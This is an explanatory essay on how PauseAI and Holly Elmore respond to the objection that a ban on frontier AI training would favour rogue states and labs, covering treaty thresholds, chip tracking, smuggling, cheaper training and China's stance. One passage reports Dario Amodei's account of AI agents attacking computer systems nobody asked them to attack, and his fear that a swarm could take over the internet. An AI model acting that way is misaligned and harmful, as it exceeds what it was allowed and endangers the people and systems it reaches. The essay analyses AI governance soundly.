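# How PauseAI and Holly Elmore answer the objection that a ban on frontier AI would empower rogue actors

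## What do PauseAI and Holly Elmore propose, and what is the objection?

PauseAI is a campaign group that wants governments to agree an international treaty halting the training of the most powerful general-purpose AI systems until developers know how to build them safely. Its members fear that companies will build AI more capable than people before anyone can control it, with results that could include human extinction. Holly Elmore, an American activist, runs a separate organisation, PauseAI US, which campaigns for the same halt. Critics commonly reply that careful developers would obey a ban while careless ones carried on, so the first dangerously capable system would belong to whoever was least willing to follow rules.

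### Two organisations

Both groups followed from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published in March 2023. The letter called on AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months, and thousands of people signed it. Two months later, Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. Its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the letter inspired PauseAI's name and that the Institute is now the group's largest single funder.

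Elmore had a Harvard doctorate and had worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank. She says in *Holly Elmore*, a short profile from the Future of Life Institute, that she founded PauseAI US after the letter because she saw something she could do that nobody else was trying.

The relation between the two groups is a little untidy. PauseAI lists Elmore among the heads of its national chapters, and PauseAI Global (2026) describes the whole network as a federation whose members keep a good deal of autonomy. But da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, call PauseAI US a distinct entity with its own leadership and approach, and Maxime Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive. So a statement from one group does not automatically commit the other. (In early 2024 Elmore still gave interviews as a representative of PauseAI, which is why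 her words from that time sometimes describe its position as well as her own.)

Neither has much money. Da Rui and Fournes put PauseAI's spending at under $600,000 in three years, across more than 15 countries, and wrote in 2026 that its funds would last until October of that year. Its largest protest, in London, drew 300 people. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a $200,000 grant to PauseAI US. The idea of a pause has spread beyond these organisations. In June 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, suggested a global pause on building the most powerful systems, according to Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026).

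### The text of the proposal

In the 9 October 2024 version of its policy document, PauseAI (2024) calls for a treaty signed by every member state of the United Nations, to be reached through a summit of national leaders. The treaty would create an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

The agency would have two kinds of approval to give. Developers would need its permission before training any new model above a certain size, for which PauseAI suggests one billion parameters, and again before releasing a model to users. Before release, independent testers would try to provoke dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. Above a much higher line the rule changes from a licence to a ban: nobody may train a general system more powerful than GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in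 March 2023, unless its safety can be guaranteed. A model crosses that line if it meets any one of three tests:

- it has more than 10^12 parameters;
- its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP;
- its developers or regulators expect its abilities to exceed GPT-4's.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. Training changes them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The total number of FLOP measures the work that went into training, which people in the field call compute. They also use that word for the chips that do the work. The number 10^25 is ten million billion billion.

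The two numerical tests overlap without being the same. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or a fragment of one:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 10^12 parameters therefore reaches 10^25 FLOP after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens, and a model a tenth of that size reaches it after training on ten times as many. Without the compute test, developers could avoid the ban by training smaller models on more text.

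The test of abilities is included because better training methods get the same ability out of less compute, so a model could stay under both numerical limits and still be dangerous. PauseAI explains this in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, but concedes that a cap on abilities is tricky to enforce because it is hard to predict, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do.

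To check that nobody is running a forbidden training run, PauseAI lists the following:

- tracking sales of GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, and tracking where the chips are;
- reports generated by the chips themselves;
- inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers;
- monitoring of energy use;
- financial intelligence;
- rewards for whistleblowers.

PauseAI thinks this is feasible because so few companies make advanced chips. It does not expect that to be enough forever, because it predicts that training costs will keep falling until someone could train a potentially superintelligent model, one far more capable than people, for a few thousand dollars. If that happens, it suggests limits on publishing new training methods and on improving chips. These would be much more intrusive than counting GPUs in a data centre.

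PauseAI has since changed the text in ways that matter for the objection. In the version of 4 February 2025, PauseAI (2025) replaced the comparison with GPT-4's abilities with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects. OpenAI reported about that score for GPT-4, so the threshold hardly moved, but an inspector can now measure it. PauseAI changed the route to a treaty more. It still wants every country's support, but it now calls the United States and China crucial and wants a process that no single country can veto. Such a treaty could presumably begin without some countries, so PauseAI comes closer here to admitting that there may be holdouts. In the version of April 2026, PauseAI (2026) keeps the methods of verification, names the body the International AI Safety Agency, and gives a large enough coalition of countries the power to block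 the release of a superhuman system, even a safe one.

PauseAI says in its *FAQ* that its ban would leave almost all existing AI systems and most future ones legal, though it wrote this when GPT-4 was near the frontier, and the leading models have since gone well beyond it. The ban would not cover narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. PauseAI chose not to define "narrow" because it thinks companies would stretch any definition, and it relies on its tests for general models instead. The agency could also approve particular large training runs, so that safety researchers could learn from bigger systems when the safety of those systems could be assured.

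PauseAI has described the condition for ending the pause in several ways. Its proposal requires knowledge of how to build such systems safely, together with democratic control over them. Its FAQ refers to "provably safe" AI, while the 2026 charter of PauseAI Global asks only for binding international safety standards. In the charter, the group also says it does not want AI development to stop permanently. Under the proposal, however, nobody would ever be allowed to train such systems if controlling them turned out to be impossible.

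### Elmore's version

In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting* (2024), Elmore asks for a global and indefinite pause on frontier AI, meaning general models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. At the time, these models cost tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Safety research and ordinary work on hardware and software would continue.

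In the Future of Life Institute interview, Elmore defines the pause by its result, which is that nobody has dangerous capabilities before people are able to mitigate the danger. She usually gives the example of limiting compute, because advanced chips come through what is basically a single supply chain and so resemble the nuclear material that governments already control. She would also consider restrictions on hardware or algorithms, or closer monitoring. Even a law that made training data ruinously expensive might be enough, although she would not campaign for one because its stated purpose would be unrelated to the danger.

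A limit of 10^25 FLOP may go out of date when somebody finds a more efficient training method. A goal defined by its result avoids that problem, but an inspector cannot check a data centre for compliance with it. Elmore concedes that nobody can say which capabilities would lead to disaster, and adds that if we knew, the problem would be mostly solved. She places the burden of proof on the companies, which she says owe the public a reasonable guarantee of safety before they can demand a list of conditions for starting again. She is prepared for the wait to last a century.

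Elmore's model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. It allows five states to keep nuclear weapons, while the other members give them up in return for access to civil nuclear technology, under inspection. Elmore likes that member states share the work of enforcement, but she suspects that the treaty's enforcement is too weak for AI, because training a model is easier to hide than building a bomb. An AI treaty might need a dedicated agency and perhaps monitoring of software. The nuclear treaty also has the kind of gaps that her critics have in mind. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea joined, cheated and left.

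### The objection

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued against a pause in September 2023, during an online debate in which Elmore also took part. The blogger Scott Alexander, who summarised the debate in *Pause For Thought*, writes that the organisers could not find anyone to defend the six-month pause. So Belrose was arguing against something close to what PauseAI and Elmore want.

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose (2023) distinguishes the pause that advocates would design from the one that governments would enact. She grants that the ideal version is a binding treaty among all governments with some potential for developing powerful AI. She does not expect such a treaty, because each country stands to gain enormous economic and military advantages by refusing to sign, or by signing and continuing in secret. A pause makes the temptation worse, because once the leaders stop, countries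 far behind have a chance to overtake them. Every government would have to be persuaded, possibly within a few years, that AI is as hard to control as the pessimists believe. Belrose rejects the comparison with the ban on chemical weapons, since general AI would be far more useful than nerve gas, and expects something more like the race for the atomic bomb.

She argues that a partial pause would backfire. The researchers who care least about safety would move to laboratories in countries without a ban, or work for them remotely. Governments outside the agreement would invest heavily in AI while their rivals were idle. Illegal laboratories would appear inside the pausing countries and rent their computing power abroad. Chips would get cheaper and smaller, making enforcement harder every year. The ban would remove the cautious developers from the race and leave the others in it. Alexander describes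 the same effect among companies, where those that care most about safety are the most likely to obey, so a pause hurts the wrong ones unless enforcement reaches the rest.

Belrose also objects to stricter enforcement, arguing that a world authority strong enough to hold every country to the ban would bring an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny. If she is right on both counts, a pause is dangerous whether it is enforced loosely, which helps rogue actors, or strictly, which creates a dangerous enforcer. Alexander finds the fear of tyranny silly, pointing out that treaties usually fail because countries do not sign them or because they do not work. His point somewhat eases the worry about tyranny but strengthens the one about rogue actors.

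PauseAI accepts that a ban could empower rogue actors. Its *Theory of Change* says the group does not expect any company or country to pause on its own, because each could gain so much by being first. Its page on how a pause might go wrong warns that if one country stops and others continue, a "non-cooperative actor" may be the first to build AI that matches human abilities in all areas, and that a ban might drive development underground, with the same result. PauseAI also accepts that a badly enforced international pause could be worse than no pause. It therefore disagrees with Belrose about whether a treaty can be enforced well enough.

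"Rogue actor" covers several kinds of opponent, and an answer that works against one may fail against another. The most obvious is a country that never joins the ban. Inspections wouldn't help, because such a country breaks no promise and has no need to hide. A shortage of chips, or pressure from the countries that did join, could hold it back. Alexander thinks that refusing to export chips to it would slow it only a little, and that its own chips would eventually be good enough. After that, the only options he sees are a diplomatic miracle or some form of coercion.

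A signatory that cheats in secret has a state's money and electricity, and a police force to discourage whistleblowers, but it must hide a very large industrial operation from inspectors and foreign intelligence services. Whether a ban can stop such a state depends almost entirely on detection.

Another opponent is a private group that gathers enough chips to train a forbidden model on its own. It is the weakest of these opponents while training remains expensive, because it has far less money than a state and has to hide from its own government as well as from others, but it gains the most as costs fall. If even one well-equipped country stays outside the treaty, the group can also get around the chip shortage by renting computing power there, as Belrose points out.

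## Could a banned training run be hidden?

PauseAI's case that cheats could be caught begins with hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, so anyone training one in secret must first obtain the chips. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* points to three companies. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC, in Taiwan, is the only manufacturer of the most advanced chips, and Nvidia, in the United States, is the only designer of the most advanced GPUs. Each of these stages is a chokepoint, where governments can restrict supply because so few firms control it. PauseAI thinks governments could track GPUs as they already track the materials for nuclear weapons.

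PauseAI argues that the finished site would also be hard to hide, because frontier training needs immense amounts of energy and custom buildings. It adds that a ban would weaken the business case for trying.

Elmore makes much the same argument from the single supply chain. In the Future of Life Institute interview, she says that chips "can be monitored really well", though she expects limits on them to work only until algorithms get better at using the same amount of compute. She has also argued that monitoring is realistic because so few developers can afford frontier training. Few developers can, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI labs of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Inspectors who watched only those companies would therefore probably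 miss most of the hardware.

PauseAI's claim about detecting secret AI development has become more confident but covers a smaller set of projects. What appear to be the earlier versions of its page on how a pause might go wrong say that tracking GPU sales could reveal "at least some underground AI development". The later versions say that tracking can detect "large-scale" development, and they add the remark about energy and buildings.

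PauseAI has consistently said that private groups are unlikely to gather enough resources in secret to train AGI (AI that matches people across all intellectual work) until at least a decade after the big technology companies can. It gives no source or calculation for the ten-year figure.

### How big is a banned run?

Some arithmetic helps here. The number of chips a run needs is

chips = training FLOP ÷ (useful FLOP per second per chip × seconds of training)

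The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, from 2022. If it does 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40% of its top speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, it does about 3.1×10^21 FLOP in 90 days. Suppose also that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or roughly $31,000 each. The paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP.

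| Training run | FLOP | H100s for 90 days | Power | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the limit in MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 | 320 | 0.45 MW | $10 million |
| At PauseAI's compute limit | 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | $100 million |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 | 160,000 | 225 MW | $5 billion |

These numbers are rough, because newer chips need less space and power for the same work, while Chinese chips need more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that draws 170 megawatts to deliver the computing power of 81,000 H100s, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, before cooling. On that hardware, a run at PauseAI's limit would need nearly 7 megawatts instead of 4.5. Grok 4 is also no longer new, and Epoch AI finds that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so the largest runs of late 2026 are probably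 several times bigger. None of this changes the comparison much, because Grok 4's training run was 50 times PauseAI's limit.

PauseAI is right that the largest training runs would be hard to hide. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the size of the Horinger site from commercial satellite images and public documents. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on the roofs, worked out how much heat these could remove, and from that estimated how much electricity the machines inside could use. They could also tell that some buildings were running from water vapour above a cooling tower and the blur of moving fans. If a few researchers outside China can do this, intelligence services can presumably do it better. But the method is imprecise, with a 90% range for the site's computing power of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. Horinger was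 also built openly, and officials held a ceremony there before the land clearing began.

A run at PauseAI's own limit, however, would use only about as much electricity as three or four thousand American homes and fill about a sixth of a single building at Horinger. If the whole site could work as efficiently as the same number of H100s, it would finish the run in under four days. Satellite images show where chips probably are but not what they are calculating, and a large data centre has plenty of legal work to do. Detecting a run of this size therefore depends on knowing who has the chips and what they are doing with them.

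Finding a hidden run by tracking chips would take very good records. Epoch AI estimates that the world had computing resources equal to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025, so a run at PauseAI's limit would have needed about one 7,000th of the total. That share keeps shrinking because world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

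### Have the chokepoints held?

PauseAI says that the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control the supply chain strongly enough to keep GPUs away from uncooperative states. The United States has partly tested this since October 2022 by restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China, a rich state with strong reasons to want them. PauseAI's claim overstates how well those restrictions have worked.

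Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equal to 660,000 H100s (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. A single buyer with all of these chips would have enough hardware for four runs the size of Grok 4, or about 200 at PauseAI's limit, but in reality many buyers share them. The range is wide mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI's middle guess is that journalists and investigators have found about a quarter of it. That guess is rough, since it is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it is consistent with PauseAI's older and more modest promise to detect "at least some".

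Other estimates also suggest large-scale smuggling. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. That gap gives PauseAI's case some support, since shipments on this scale leave traces in ordinary trade statistics, but the traces were found only after the chips had been shipped.

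Chinese companies can also rent chips located abroad, which is generally legal. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Tracking only a chip's owner and location would not show who was renting it, so a treaty would also need rules for cloud companies.

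These figures are a better guide to what would happen if a large country stayed outside a treaty than if it joined. Epoch AI notes that selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so smugglers need to avoid only foreign governments. If China had signed a treaty, its own police would be looking for them too.

China can also make its own chips, which somewhat weakens the argument PauseAI bases on its list of monopolies. Huawei designs them and SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, produces them without TSMC. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that in 2026 Huawei will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and that its flagship will be a seventh as powerful as Nvidia's B300. In total, Huawei's chips would provide roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until at least 2030. One reason is that SMIC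 cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Another is that Huawei has less high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's usable supply will be 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and 11 times Huawei's in 2028.

Horinger, probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. So the chokepoints have kept China well behind at the frontier, but they have not kept its computing power anywhere near PauseAI's limit. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026. Even if each had only half the power of an H100, a year's output would be enough for more than 200 runs of 10^25 FLOP at the same time.

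Chinese chips are harder to train on. Epoch AI describes their software as bug-prone and poorly documented. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips when they can get them, but thinks training on domestic ones is possible at extra cost. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

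A training run can also be spread across several sites. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres, and Epoch AI names wider distribution as one way for developers to keep increasing their compute. Because each site can be smaller, this weakens the argument that buildings and power lines would reveal a banned run. It weakens the argument about tracking chips much less, since the run still needs at least as many chips in total, along with good connections between the sites. Distribution is therefore a serious problem for inspectors who depend on spotting giant buildings, but only a nuisance if they have a reliable register of chips.

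### Cheaper training

The size of a dangerous run, treated as fixed so far, falls as people find better training methods. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. On that trend, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in October 2024, when PauseAI published its proposal, would take about 1.1×10^24 FLOP two years later, which about 360 H100s could do in 90 days.

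DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how this catches up with a fixed limit. According to its technical report, the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. For a model built this way, the rule of thumb for training compute counts only the parameters in use:

6 × (3.7×10^10) × (1.48×10^13) ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

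This is in line with the figure of about 4×10^24 that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further. (It also offers a check on the table. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, which works out at 3.3×10^14 useful FLOP per second per chip, a little below the assumed 4×10^14.)

V3 would have passed two of PauseAI's three tests. It has fewer than 10^12 parameters, and its training used a third of the permitted compute. It would have failed the abilities test, because DeepSeek reported that it scored 88.5% on MMLU, above the 86% in PauseAI's 2025 text. So the only rule that would have stopped V3 requires somebody to predict a model's abilities before training it. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for about eight weeks, and an inspector who found them halfway through would have seen a run well under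 the compute limit.

The same trend casts doubt on PauseAI's figure of a decade. Suppose the first company to build AGI needs a training run the size of Grok 4's, with 160,000 H100s. If the compute required then falls threefold a year, a private group would need 3,200 H100s after about three and a half years, 320 after less than six, and three after ten. If AGI instead takes a hundred times as much compute as Grok 4, the requirement falls to 3,200 chips after nearly eight years. These estimates don't account for chips getting cheaper. A ten-year lead is possible, but only if AGI takes an extraordinary amount of compute or progress in training methods slows a lot.

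A pause might well slow this progress. Elmore expects that companies would lose funding and that machine-learning engineers would take other jobs, some of them permanently. The threefold trend comes from years in which many well-paid people worked on the problem and often published their findings, so it would probably change if they stopped, though nobody knows by how much. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own, and another such discovery might come with little warning.

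### Can a ban reach ideas?

PauseAI would limit the publication of new training methods, including those that spread training over many sites. It suggests enforcing these limits by the means governments already use against illegal pornography. Those means make the material harder to find but don't eliminate it, and a rogue laboratory needs only one copy of a good algorithm. A laboratory could also discover the method for itself. PauseAI also supports pausing work on new training methods, but admits that this would be harder to enforce than rules on compute, "because hardware is easier to trace than software".

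Its proposed limits on hardware look more practical. They would cover lithography, chip design and new kinds of hardware such as photonic chips, which compute with light. The chokepoints help again here because the most advanced chips still depend on a few very large companies, which a government can order to stop in a way it can't order every programmer in the world.

PauseAI's founder, Meindertsma, has since helped to write a fuller plan. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) concedes that new methods would soon make any fixed threshold out of date. It proposes that a panel of experts revise the threshold regularly, lowering it whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. This would keep the threshold up to date but make the inspectors' job harder, because each reduction would bring smaller and more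 numerous clusters under the ban.

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, sets its limit roughly where such cuts would lead. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of PauseAI's limit, and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. DeepSeek-V3 would have been illegal on compute alone. But a run at the new limit needs only about 320 H100s and less than half a megawatt, so it could not be spotted by its buildings or electricity use. The draft therefore controls the chips directly, requiring any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

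This means finding the chips that already exist, including the smuggled ones. Scher and colleagues reject registering only new chips, which would be easier, because they argue that the danger depends on how many chips are left unmonitored, even if those become a small share of the world's stock. They also think voluntary registration would fail, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was holding some back. Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the machines until engineers develop tamper-resistant ways for chips to report what they are doing.

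The draft would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they include the ban because they see no other way to stop AI abilities from growing under a fixed limit on compute. They think it is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. A state could watch that many people, but it would find it harder to learn what they had discovered. Scher and colleagues do not claim that the system would be safe if someone found a method that needed far less compute than current ones. If the threefold trend continued, they write, ordinary consumer computers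 would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

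## What if a country refuses to join, or someone cheats?

Elmore does not expect a ban to catch every forbidden training run. She wants the pause to start early enough that someone who breaks it without getting caught still can't build anything dangerous.

### The cushion

In early 2024, Elmore told the Future of Life Institute that a good pause "should be robust and it should have a cushion", meaning a wide distance between what the ban permits and what would be dangerous. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, also from early 2024, she described somebody gathering "a bunch of loose compute" and training a model beyond the limit. That run might reach superintelligence if the world had stopped just short of it. With a wide cushion, the cheater would have a better model than anyone else, but probably not a catastrophic one.

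Elmore treats the risk of cheating, which her critics cite as a reason not to pause at all, as a reason to pause sooner. She rejects what Alexander calls a surgical pause, which would let developers learn as much as they safely can and stop them at the last moment. To her, this is like planning to brake just before a cliff when nobody knows where the cliff is.

How long a cushion lasts depends on how fast training methods improve:

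years = log(D ÷ R) ÷ log(g)

Here D is the compute needed to build a dangerous model with today's methods, R is the compute a cheat can gather, and g is the factor by which methods improve each year. Suppose D is 50 times R. If methods keep improving threefold a year, as they have recently, the cheat could build a dangerous model after about three and a half years. If the pause slowed progress to 1.5-fold a year, it would take nearly ten. If D is only five times R, it would take a year and a half at the recent rate and four years at the slower one. The argument is therefore strongest if the pause both starts early and slows research.

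Elmore concedes that a pause may start too late. She told the Future of Life Institute that if loose chips and achievable improvements in methods are already enough to reach the danger zone, a pause is "not the right policy at that point", or at least not "without targeted enforcement". It might then be better to watch the groups closest to the danger and look for other ways to reduce the risk.

When she said this, GPT-4 was still near the frontier, and she regretted that governments had not capped everyone at its level during the British AI safety summit a few months before. The frontier has since moved a long way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He describes a swarm of AI agents that attacked computer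 systems nobody had asked them to attack, and worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. This is one man's forecast, and such a takeover would fall short of extinction. But if he is roughly right, a pause at today's frontier would have a cushion of months.

A treaty could restore some of the cushion by setting its limit below today's frontier, as PauseAI's compute limit does. This would help against a group that has to train a model from scratch, but much less against one that starts from a stolen or downloaded model, because most of the training is already done. So by Elmore's own test, a pause that began now would need the targeted enforcement she mentions, aimed at whoever holds the best models and enough chips to improve them. Her argument still favours pausing soon, since another year of progress would make the cushion thinner, but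 it no longer gives much reason to be relaxed about cheats.

Starting early also has a drawback that Elmore may underrate. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries people, so researchers could not have used the time well. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from bacteria, but calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, an early pause is safest from cheating but least useful for research. Elmore thinks theoretical work could make progress without frontier models. She is also suspicious of the companies' preference for safety research that requires building the models first, because that approach earns them billions. Her suspicion may be fair, but it doesn't show that the theoretical work would succeed.

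### Hardware overhang

The cushion could also disappear during the pause. According to the hardware overhang objection, chips and training methods might keep improving while nobody was allowed to use them for frontier models, and the first developer to start again would then jump far past anything researchers had studied. PauseAI quotes Belrose's version, in which the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, the same sum would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty.

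PauseAI calls this a serious concern, though it thinks there are strong arguments that an overhang is unlikely. It would also restrict hardware improvements, and it says nobody should lift the pause until people know how to build safe AI, whatever chips exist by then. That is a reasonable answer if the pause ends by agreement, but a cheat wouldn't wait for agreement and could use everything that had built up.

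Elmore replies that much less would build up than critics assume. AI data centres are by far the largest users of these chips, and manufacturers would not keep making them at the same rate just to store them. As she put it, "there's only so many Pixar movies" to render with the rest. Research would slow too, as money and engineers went elsewhere. She also cites a study by AI Impacts, a research group, which looked for overhangs in other technologies and, she says, didn't really find any. One reader of the group's blog objected that AI may be unusual. Progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, so nothing accumulates during a halt, but progress in AI may be limited by compute, which will get cheaper with or without a pause.

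Her point about demand looks weaker now than it did in 2024. The pause would stop companies from training new frontier models but let them keep running the old ones, which also takes many chips of much the same kind. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten in March 2026, the supporter of a pause offers the reassurance that people could keep the chatbots they already use. But the more useful those chatbots are, the more chips companies will keep buying to run them. Only direct limits on chip production, like those PauseAI proposes, would address that demand.

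Elmore considers better training methods a bigger problem than better chips, and calls them "the most serious technical objection to a pause". Some arithmetic supports this. Over a five-year pause, hardware would become four times better value at Belrose's rate, while methods improving threefold a year would cut the compute needed by a factor of 243. Together, these would make the same money go nearly a thousand times as far. If the pause slowed the improvement in methods to 1.5-fold a year, the combined figure would be about 30. The outcome therefore depends heavily on her prediction that research would slow, which nobody has tested. She concludes that governments would have to monitor algorithms as well as chips, and that rules on compute would need to get stricter every year.

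### Would China sign?

A country that refuses to join can build frontier AI openly, with all its own chips and engineers, and if it is rich, no safety margin would last long. Critics nearly always name China as the country they have in mind.

PauseAI argues that China has reasons to want a treaty. Its government already regulates AI more strictly than almost any other, and a government that wants so much control has more to fear from a technology that nobody can control. At a 2023 UN Security Council meeting on AI, China was the only country to mention the possibility of a pause. PauseAI expects China to welcome a treaty that reliably stops everyone else too. Elmore, who says she has no special knowledge of the subject, adds that the Communist Party needs to control what chatbots say about it, and that China may be building AI mainly to keep up with the United States. If so, she says, an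 American offer to stop "would go a long way".

Some evidence supports their side. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects warnings from prominent Chinese scientists. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for example, told the UN Security Council that AI poses a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term, and he has signed a call to pause giant AI experiments. But scientists do not decide Chinese policy, just as the Americans who signed similar letters do not decide American policy.

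The Chinese government's recent reactions are less encouraging. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed slowing AI down in steps, ending with an attempt at coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. He also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI". Chinese researchers complained that Amodei wanted cooperation and containment at the same time.

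This was not a refusal of PauseAI's treaty, which would bind American companies as tightly as Chinese ones, but it does reveal a problem. PauseAI relies on Western control of the chip supply to restrain countries that stay out, and to Beijing that control looks like an effort to keep China behind. The more firmly governments use it before there is a treaty, the harder it may be to persuade China that the treaty is about safety.

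Amodei now puts the chance of China joining a global pause at "very low" but says "we should try", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He thinks China is more likely to limit its own AI because powerful systems threaten the Communist Party. This is similar to PauseAI's argument about a controlling government, except that Amodei's version doesn't involve a treaty.

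Alexander's supporter argues instead that China has more to gain from stopping the race because it is losing. Readers of Astral Codex Ten replied that China could use the pause to build chip factories and then break the treaty, having cut the American lead from perhaps ten years to two. PauseAI's limits on hardware are meant to address this kind of danger, but they would make the treaty much harder to negotiate. Another reader suggested that both governments might deliberately agree on weak inspections because they wanted the freedom to cheat more than they wanted to catch each other. *Local detours on a narrow path* argues that research on how China is governed gives many reasons to expect treaty mechanisms to fail there.

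### Punishing a country that stays out

PauseAI says that countries that don't comply should be punished. It writes that economic sanctions may be enough, but that "military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases", which it does not define. It expects governments to be willing to enforce a ban this way once they understand the danger, because an uncontrollable system built abroad would threaten their own people and so become a matter of national security.

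Other supporters of a ban have drafted treaty language with similar duties. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would require members to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to prevent the development of superintelligence in countries outside the treaty. Only members could own or operate the relevant chips, which gives governments a reason to join, much as the nuclear treaty offers civil technology in return for giving up the bomb.

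Such threats could work against a small country that hoped to get rich by renting data centres to illegal laboratories, because it would depend on imported chips that larger countries could cut off. China would be harder to coerce. It makes some of its own chips, and sanctions on it would hurt the countries that imposed them. It also has nuclear weapons, so an attack on its data centres could start the kind of catastrophe that the treaty is supposed to prevent. The United States would be at least as hard to coerce, and most of the leading companies are American. PauseAI's escalating punishments are therefore least believable against the two countries most able to build frontier AI, so both would have to agree to the treaty.

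A pause might not need to include every country at first. Elmore says in *Pause World* that even a treaty between the United States and China alone would be an improvement and a strong base for extending the pause to other countries.

### Should the leader stop first?

Elmore wants a treaty, but she also thinks the United States should pause whether or not China does. One of her reasons is that, because the United States is in the lead, other countries won't believe it takes the danger seriously until it shows it is willing to slow down.

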